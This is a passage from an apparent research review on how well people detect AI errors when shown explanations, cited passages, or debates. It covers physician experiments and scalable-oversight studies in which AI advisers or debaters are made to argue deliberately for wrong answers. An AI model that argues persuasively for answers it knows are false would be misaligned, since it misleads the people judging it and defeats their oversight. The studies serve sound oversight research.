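A rationale-only explanation occasionally contains evidence that the answer is wrong. In Kim's experiment, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this sort. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent.

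Contradictions were also the most common reason people in Si's experiment gave for rejecting a wrong explanation when they had no passages (41 percent of cases). For example, ChatGPT judged a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false but gave details that supported it. One participant said the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

Checking an explanation for contradictions can reveal an error, but a consistent explanation may still be entirely false. The check also depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues to the remaining mistakes. Kim and colleagues also did not randomly assign the three contradictions to questions, so the questions that had them may have been easier for other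 reasons.

### Evidence placed beside the answer

Moving the evidence closer should help if people ignore links because opening them is a nuisance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in boxes on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and participants could reveal the text with one click. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, and the AI was right on half of them. For each claim, participants could use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research.

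Sixty-four percent of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. In Kim's experiment, 15 percent opened at least one link every time and 61 percent never opened any. The placement of the evidence is a plausible cause of the difference, but the two studies differ in other ways. Warren's participants had to decide whether an assessment was ready for release, which may have encouraged them to be careful, and many of the explanations they read referred directly to the documents. To isolate the effect of placement, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to links or on-screen text.

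One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

| Shown with the verdict | Opened every document | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |
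| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| All participants | 64% | 73% | 36% |

People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents, so the explanation replaced some checking. Yet the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. One possible reason is that these explanations included some evidence. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the explanation quoted a document's statement that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less", which a reader could look for in the document. Warren and colleagues suggest that tying explanations to evidence in this way makes flawed arguments easier to notice.

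The study cannot show that the evidence itself reduced overreliance, because all three groups had it. The 36 percent is also not directly comparable with the much higher acceptance of wrong answers in the studies by Kim and Si. People in those studies had to give an answer, whereas Warren's participants could decline a prediction without penalty by asking for more research. They did so for 27 percent of the right predictions.

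Even when people had the documents at hand, the AI's stated certainty influenced them. They used 63 percent of its high-certainty predictions and 47 percent of its low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that both kinds were equally likely to be right.

In a pilot study, researchers first asked people whether each claim was true. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, and added a five-minute time limit. When the evidence is short and sufficient, the AI may help most by finding it.

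The documents also had no named authors, and participants complained about this. They could check whether a document supported the AI's verdict, but not whether the document was reliable. Some took statistics as a sign of a trustworthy source, which is a poor guide because anyone can include numbers.

More detailed evidence does not always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. One interface showed ordinary source citations. The other split the AI's answers into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, and marked any without support. The more detailed interface lowered trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but the edited texts stayed about as close to the AI's drafts as they did with ordinary citations. People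 also found it harder to use. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the text people left unchanged may have been accurate.

### What the comparison supports

In all three studies that compared sources with explanations, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had passages or links than when they had only the model's reasons. Irons's experiment is the most convincing because everyone saw the same kind of answer, although the instruction to justify every answer probably enlarged the difference. In all three studies, people with sources also accepted fewer right answers, or gave fewer right judgments where the AI was right.

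Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct decisions therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Explanations would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 70 percent of the time in Si's study, 74 percent in Irons's and 75 percent in Kim's. These thresholds assume that people would judge right and wrong AI answers as accurately as they did in each study. Current models exceed the thresholds on many factual questions.

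But most of this advantage comes from deferring to the AI. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, Si's participants would score about 84 percent with explanations and 78 percent with passages, but they would score 95 percent by accepting every verdict. Source passages make more sense where an undetected error does much more harm than an unnecessary check, as with a false citation in a court filing.

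None of this establishes complementary performance, which only one of the four main studies measured.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 59% | 78% | Measured, not found |
| Kim and colleagues | Pilot study only | Fixed at 50% | Not measured |
| Irons and colleagues | Not measured | Set at about 70% | Not measured |
| Warren and colleagues | Not measured | Fixed at 50% | Not measured |

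In Si's experiment, people who saw the explanation did better than people alone but worse than ChatGPT alone. People who saw only the passages also did worse than ChatGPT, but they never saw the AI's verdict, so they were not receiving advice in the usual sense. People who saw both came within about a point of ChatGPT's accuracy.

Participants in Irons's study judged answers more accurately than they would have by accepting all of them, which would have been right 70 percent of the time. They were usefully detecting errors, but as in González's experiment, they did not have to replace the answers they rejected. The AI's accuracy was also artificially low. The language model had originally extracted all 15 answers correctly, and the researchers had to make it produce wrong ones, so no human-AI team could have been more accurate than the AI alone on the original task.

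## Experiments with physicians who see cited sources

Physicians should be better than most people at using a cited passage, because they know the vocabulary and are used to deciding whether a guideline applies to a particular patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested whether physicians can tell right advice from wrong when the evidence is on the screen. Physicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone.

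### Forty-six physicians and 736 decisions

The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. For this experiment, a language model, Llama-4 Scout, chose one option in a multiple-choice question and listed the passages it had used. The physicians therefore saw an answer and some evidence, but no written argument.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after their residency. Each answered 16 questions from public collections of medical exam questions. Every question had three steps:

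1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the first answer.

The same language model had highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without being given CORA's choice. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings. Physicians never learned whether CORA was right.

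Most people in Kim's experiment with links never opened one. In this experiment, physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so unopened sources cannot explain the errors they missed. They may still have read quickly, since the whole session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent when they worked alone to 82.6 percent with CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Of the 736 decisions, 498 were right both with and without CORA, and 105 were wrong both times. With CORA, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. The table splits these four groups by whether CORA was right, using counts calculated from the published figures.

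| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. On the pool of questions from which the researchers drew their sample, it was right 86.4 percent of the time. CORA raised the physicians' accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, but they were still 4.9 points less accurate than CORA alone. It therefore augmented the physicians without producing complementary performance, even though they could see the cited evidence.

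Trials in which physicians saw no citations had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on managing patients, but physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

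### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues measure reliance with two rates, which count only cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted CORA's answer when only CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when only they were right. Perfect judgment would bring both rates to 100 percent.

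The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 percent) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent). They were more willing to change their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong, than the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, who adopted right advice about half as often.

Both rates differed greatly according to whether the physician had rated at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer.

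| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when none did. The samples are small, and the 95 percent intervals for how often physicians kept their right answer are wide, at 17 to 53 percent with such a passage and 79 to 100 percent without one. But the intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

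*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two rates and found a similar trade-off for explanations that show examples. People who saw examples adopted right advice more often than people who saw feature-importance explanations, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

### Why the physicians fell short of the AI

The drop in resistance accounts for little of the gap between the physicians and CORA, though it is the most alarming result. The physicians' final answers were wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right, and right in only 31 where CORA was wrong. In 61 of the 67, the physicians had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's correct one.

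Even if the physicians had resisted wrong advice every time they knew better, they would have reached only 625 right answers, against CORA's 644. With their actual resistance, they would have needed to adopt right advice in at least 147 of the 171 cases (86 percent). Rejecting right advice therefore lowered their accuracy far more than being misled did. A clinic might still worry more about the misleading passages, because advice that leads a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis causes harm that would not otherwise have happened.

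The physicians' ratings of the passages helped predict whether CORA was right. The published percentages imply that physicians found a supportive passage in 568 decisions, and that CORA was right in 92 percent of them. They found none in the other 168, and CORA was right in 73 percent of those. But the physicians' own first answers were right in only 58 percent of those 168 decisions, so relying on CORA was the better choice even when its passages seemed unhelpful.

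If physicians had accepted CORA's answer whenever a passage seemed to support it and kept their own first answer otherwise, they would have been correct in 84.1 percent of the 736 decisions. This is slightly better than they actually did, but worse than CORA alone. To beat CORA, they needed a more accurate way to check its answers, or better answers of their own when CORA's failed the check.

Complementary performance would be even harder to achieve with a stronger model. The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic can run it on its own computers, which matters for identifiable patient data. On the 2,207 questions they used to compare models, GPT-5 was right 93 percent of the time with the same search system, and almost as often without it.

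### Passages that are relevant but prove nothing

A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes, for example, the case of a 24-year-old woman with a very fast, regular heartbeat and a history of poorly controlled asthma. An AI without access to outside sources recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment for this heart rhythm. But adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways in someone with asthma, so the right answer was another drug, verapamil.

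A guideline passage that names adenosine as the first treatment would be accurate and on topic, but it would not support giving adenosine to this patient. To see this, a reader has to connect the passage with her history of asthma and know about an exception that the passage may not mention. Unlike the sentence about Einstein's birthplace, a passage about treatment often has to be combined with facts about the patient and other rules to answer a question.

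Chanda and colleagues call the mismatch between apparent and real support "grounding miscalibration." By the same calculation, physicians found a supportive passage for about 81 percent of CORA's right answers and half of its wrong ones (46 of 92). When CORA was wrong, it made little visible difference whether physicians had been right at first. Those who had been right found a supportive passage in 23 of 48 cases, and those who had been wrong found one in 23 of 44.

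This may be partly because the researchers told physicians to rate whether the passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer correct. A physician could therefore say that a passage seemed to favour a wrong option while knowing that the option was wrong. The instruction does not explain why 15 of those 23 physicians then changed their own answer.

Physicians also had low to moderate agreement with one another on whether individual passages supported an answer, though they agreed more on whether any of a question's passages did. If dermatologists reading the same highlighted text cannot agree on whether it supports an answer, the text does little to make the answer demonstrable.

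The researchers argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, which assumes that the answer key was right. Some of the apparent failures could come from an outdated key or an ambiguous question, in which case the physician and the passage may both have been at least partly right.

### Causes the experiment cannot separate

The researchers did not assign supportive or unsupportive passages at random, so the ratings may partly reflect what physicians already believed. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch answers. Harder questions may also have led to more misleading passages and made physicians less confident. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. This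 would show whether apparent support itself changes decisions.

No group in the experiment saw CORA's answer without the passages, so the gain of 11.8 points may have come mostly from the answer rather than the passages. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its first answers without help, but a second look alone probably did little. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt, although these questions were probably the hardest.

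The sample also favoured CORA because it contained only questions for which the search system had rated its own evidence sufficient, fewer than half of the full collection. The physicians answered written questions with fixed options, without examining a patient or consulting a colleague. In a clinic they could look for the missing exception elsewhere, but they would also have other work to do.

### Published research, heatmaps and written reasons

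The idea of giving clinicians sources comes partly from how they check one another. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues found that clinicians often refer to scientific literature when validating a colleague's suggestion. The researchers then designed a tool that uses GPT-3 to find and summarise research relevant to an AI's recommendation. In Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023), Yang describes prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care, and says the clinicians the team interviewed appreciated the evidence.

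Yan and colleagues asked three physicians to compare an AI model's reasoning with and without outside tools, such as literature search and medical calculators. The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84 percent of 315 cases, but they sometimes ranked wrong answers highest. They ranked AI answers rather than deciding cases with and without AI help, so the study cannot show whether the visible evidence improved their decisions.

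In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

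Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice do not clearly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent of the time when they saw the short answer. They followed wrong advice most often when the model listed five possible diagnoses, accepting a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 percent of the time.

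The step-by-step version was also right on 80 percent of the cases, compared with 75 percent for the short answer, a difference of one case in 20. It still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when they included only the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong.

A common feature-importance explanation for images is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the AI's prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and an AI that was right on about 79 percent of them. Every group saw the AI's prediction and a confidence score, and some groups also saw a heatmap, similar images or a language model's reasons.

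The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time without the AI and about 33 percent of the time with it. The plain prediction helped them most. Even with help, they were still far less accurate than the AI, probably in part because they did not adopt many of its right answers.

### Whether expertise improves checking

Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, whereas lay people did not. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of 623 lay people judging whether a mole was cancerous fell by 14.6 percentage points with the plain prediction and 21.1 points with a language model's reasons. However, this comparison makes the physicians look more resistant than they were, because they had the harder task of naming a condition out of hundreds and, at 11.5 percent, had little accuracy to lose.

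The researchers therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, overall, the effect weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

A mammography experiment allows a clearer comparison, because radiologists at every level of experience did the same task and started out about equally accurate. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews this experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard risk categories. The supposed AI was right on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

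| Radiologists' experience | Right without wrong advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the others, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice wrong, even though they could check the advice against the image. After ten correct suggestions at the start, they may have thought they did not need to look as carefully.

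Expertise offers little protection against an AI's errors when the physician and the AI find the same cases difficult. A physician who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have been wrong without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's mistake in 93 of 120 observations where it was wrong, but in 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI had already been wrong. Similarly, 44 of the 61 wrong final answers that followed wrong advice from CORA had been wrong from the start.

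General training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. Physicians who received recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received recommendations without them.

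A warning about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light may have helped them decide which recommendations to check, or simply which ones to distrust, but it gave them no evidence about the patient.

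## Experiments in which people judge answers they could not find themselves

The physicians who used CORA answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly without it. Checking an AI's advice is harder for people who could not have found the answer alone, because the advice draws on knowledge they lack or a document they have not read. They can still check parts of it, for example by looking up a quotation or noticing a contradiction, but even these checks take some knowledge.

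AI safety researchers study this problem as "scalable oversight", or how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Several of their experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories, mostly science fiction, of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so people with only a few minutes need help to answer the questions.

### Opposing arguments with excerpts

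In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. No AI took part, and the writers stood in for a future system that could argue either side.

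The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story on the screen. When they were also given excerpts, they could click on one to see it in context. With the story alone, they answered 63 to 70 percent of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. With excerpts as well, they answered 72 to 74 percent correctly. With both excerpts and arguments, they answered 68 to 72 percent correctly, so adding arguments to the excerpts did not improve accuracy.

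These arguments did not respond to each other, and 90 seconds is very short. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Writers added counter-arguments, and judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. With excerpts alone, they answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time and incorrectly 17.5 percent. When they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, they answered correctly 72.2 percent of the time and incorrectly 20.7 percent. The difference was not significant.

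One question asked what an alien ship's main concern was. Both answers said it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, but one said to its masters and the other said to bounty hunters. The side arguing for bounty hunters quoted real lines about the masters and inferred that they must be hunters. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge could confirm the quotations in seconds, but would have to read much of the story to be sure that nothing in it suggested bounty hunters.

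### Questioning an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people freely question an Anthropic chat model that was weak by today's standards. One group had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, choosing from four options. They could scroll through the story, and the AI had the full text. Another group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, without a text to consult or web search.

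| | Story questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49% | 57% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 59% | 57% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method tested | 67% | 66% |
| People with the AI | 77% | 75% |

This is complementary performance on both tasks, but the sample was tiny. Each group had five people, and the researchers left out the best unaided scorer in each because they outperformed the AI. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with the AI and then a different 100 without it. They learned the right answer after each question. People usually can't do this when they rely on an AI for something they don't know.

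Participants working on the stories often asked the AI for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. When the AI only paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive term it had used, such as "radium gun". On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately and reset the conversation between questions to see whether the AI contradicted itself. They still sometimes accepted false claims that the AI made confidently, because they knew too little about the subject.

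People could also have reached these scores without checking anything. Suppose they knew the answers to 43 percent of the exam questions and guessed among four options on the rest. They would score 57 percent alone, which matches their actual score. If they instead accepted the AI's answers on the rest, they would score about 76 percent, assuming the AI was right on 57 percent of those questions. The real teams scored 75 percent.

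Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found some support for this explanation when they reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a replication showed the same pattern. This is consistent with people doing best when they already knew the answer or quickly deferred, but hard questions may also have led to longer conversations. On the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

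### Why the two experiments disagree

Only Bowman's participants gained, probably because the experiments made different comparisons. Access and time don't explain the difference, because Bowman's participants and the judges in Parrish's follow-up all had the text and up to five minutes. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have relevant excerpts. Bowman and colleagues compared people who had only the story with people who also had an AI, which found excerpts among other things. Excerpts helped in Parrish's first experiment too. The results are therefore compatible if a hurried reader gains a good deal from being shown the right passage and little from reading an argument about it.

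The AI's answer was also informative in itself, since the AI was right more often than unaided people on the stories. Parrish's judges always saw one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so they could not treat the existence of an argument for an answer as evidence that it was right.

Dialogue may also have contributed, because people could ask for evidence that the AI's first reply had left out. Bowman's experiment cannot show how much this mattered, because no group received the AI's answer with a fixed set of excerpts.

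Fok and Weld label Bowman's explanations checkable but not Parrish's. Bowman's use of dialogue hardly justifies this distinction on its own, since Parrish's judges could see an excerpt in context with one click, while Bowman's participants had to search for it. Parrish's experiments are also not evidence of a failure to achieve complementary performance, because there was no AI for the judges to outperform.

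### Debates judged without the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made judges more dependent on the AI by having them answer questions about a story they could not see. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser or read its arguments. The researchers had this adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

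The judges could trust the quotations because a program compared each one with the story, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to believe only verified quotations. An exact match shows that the words are in the story, but a later passage may still contradict them.

The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, who made 953 judgments in the test phase. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent with a single adviser, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

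An opposing adviser can make checking easier by finding what the other has left out. A judge who hears only one side has to guess which passage is missing and ask for it. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and has a reason to quote that passage. The judges' mistakes fit this account. When a single adviser argued for a wrong answer, judges most often erred because they failed to draw out the key quotations. In debates, they most often erred because the side with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations.

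Khan's judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds than when they only read the transcript. This is some evidence that dialogue was not the main cause of Bowman's result. But Khan's judges had no text to check the replies against, and the opposing debater may already have raised the points the judges would have asked about.

Persuasive arguments can also make checking harder, because they give the judge more to read and more claims to assess. Khan and colleagues tested this only with AI judges, which were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments and least accurate when they saw arguments without the quotation system. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The human judges in Parrish's study were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its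 argument was longer, although wrong answers had arguments just as long as right ones.

Khan and colleagues caution that debate may not work without verified evidence, because a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to discover this.

### Claims with no text to quote

Two later experiments tested debate on questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after an AI debate, but changed from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after hearing a single AI adviser. Hearing only one side reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

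In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five conditions on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who knows that supersonic airliners were already flying can reject the false statement at once, but someone who believes they never existed will find it more plausible and must first decide which debater to believe about the aircraft.

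Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single adviser. The improvement after a debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate is better than one adviser is weaker. The published percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and 57.6 percent is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

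Combining several people's judgments helped more. When the researchers weighted the judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent just before they talked and 62.2 percent afterward.

Confidence predicted accuracy better in Khan's experiment, where judges were given verified quotations, than in Carro's. When judges were at least 75 percent confident after a debate, they were right 94 percent of the time in Khan's experiment and 74 percent of the time in Carro's. The tasks differ in other ways, but one would expect this difference if verified quotations help people tell when they have settled a question.

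### Beating the AI as well as the unaided judge

Debate experiments usually measure only human augmentation, which is whether people do better with AI help than without it. The judges in Khan's experiment improved greatly by this measure, reaching 88 percent accuracy after a debate. But GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer about 92.5 percent of the time when it could read the story, so a person who always accepted its answer would probably have done better than the judges.

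The single adviser in these experiments also differs from an ordinary AI, which gives the answer it rates as most likely. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always follows it is right 50 percent of the time, which is an easy baseline to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with a method such as debate than with a leading model that simply argued for its preferred answer.

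They ran two experiments with AI answers that were right 75 percent of the time. The questions had two options and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each without outside sources, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. In the other, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched them online for about 20 minutes per question. Another ten people did the research without AI.

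In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and questions from nine collections, including QuALITY. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident.

| Experiment | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 55% | 71% | 75% |
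| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues, two likely answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 85–93% |

The last figure in the table comes from five other models that answered Carro's questions before seeing any debate. The human scores are artificially low because of how the researchers balanced people's beliefs, but the gap is far too wide for this to explain all of it.

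In Recchia's conversation experiment, people found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. However, the published accuracy implies that people also ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the AI had been right. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate where the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

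Online research gave people a source independent of the AI, but it made them more confident in the AI's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people more confident in all of it. Some questions looked easy to check, such as one where two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry" differed in a single word, which a reader could look up. On legal and medical questions, people had to know which rule applied before they could search for it.

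The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer clustered around the AI's own score of 75 percent, as one would expect if most of them deferred to it. Their standard deviation was 4 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the group without AI. The two best researchers without AI scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had it. This shows that people could often find the answers themselves, but the group without AI had only ten people, too few to show that the AI's advice kept others from finding them.

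Xu's participants outscored the AI by 0.6 percentage points, a tiny difference on a test set of 122 questions. Their gains came mainly from accepting correct suggestions. Showing people the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

Across the full range of questions, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy from 68.9 to about 78 percent. Choosing by stated confidence raised it by only 0.4 points, partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

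## Records of whether people check AI answers in everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people an answer and some evidence and asked them to judge it. The physicians who used CORA could not continue until they had rated every passage. Someone who asks a chatbot about an application deadline has to decide for themselves whether to check the answer, and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was right. Chat logs, browsing data, surveys and court records each show part of what people do when the choice is theirs.

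### How people reply to a chatbot's answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to have recorded.

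A language model read each answer and reply, along with some of the earlier conversation, and gave the reply one of four labels:

- Checking means asking for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, without offering a different answer.
- Challenging means disputing the answer, pointing out an error or proposing a correction.
- Accepting means carrying on without doing either. The user does not have to express agreement.
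- Not qualifying covers the rest, such as replies that ignore the answer and answers that make no checkable claim.

Suppose a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday, according to an official notice. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking the claim, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging it. A reply that does both counts as challenging.

About three quarters of the replies qualified. In 71.3 percent of these, people accepted the answer, and in the other 28.7 percent they checked or challenged it. Biswas and Lin do not give separate totals for checking and challenging, but they report how often each kind of reply followed another.

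| Previous reply | Next reply accepts | Checks | Challenges | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checked | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenged | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |
| Did not qualify | 39.9% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 44.2% |

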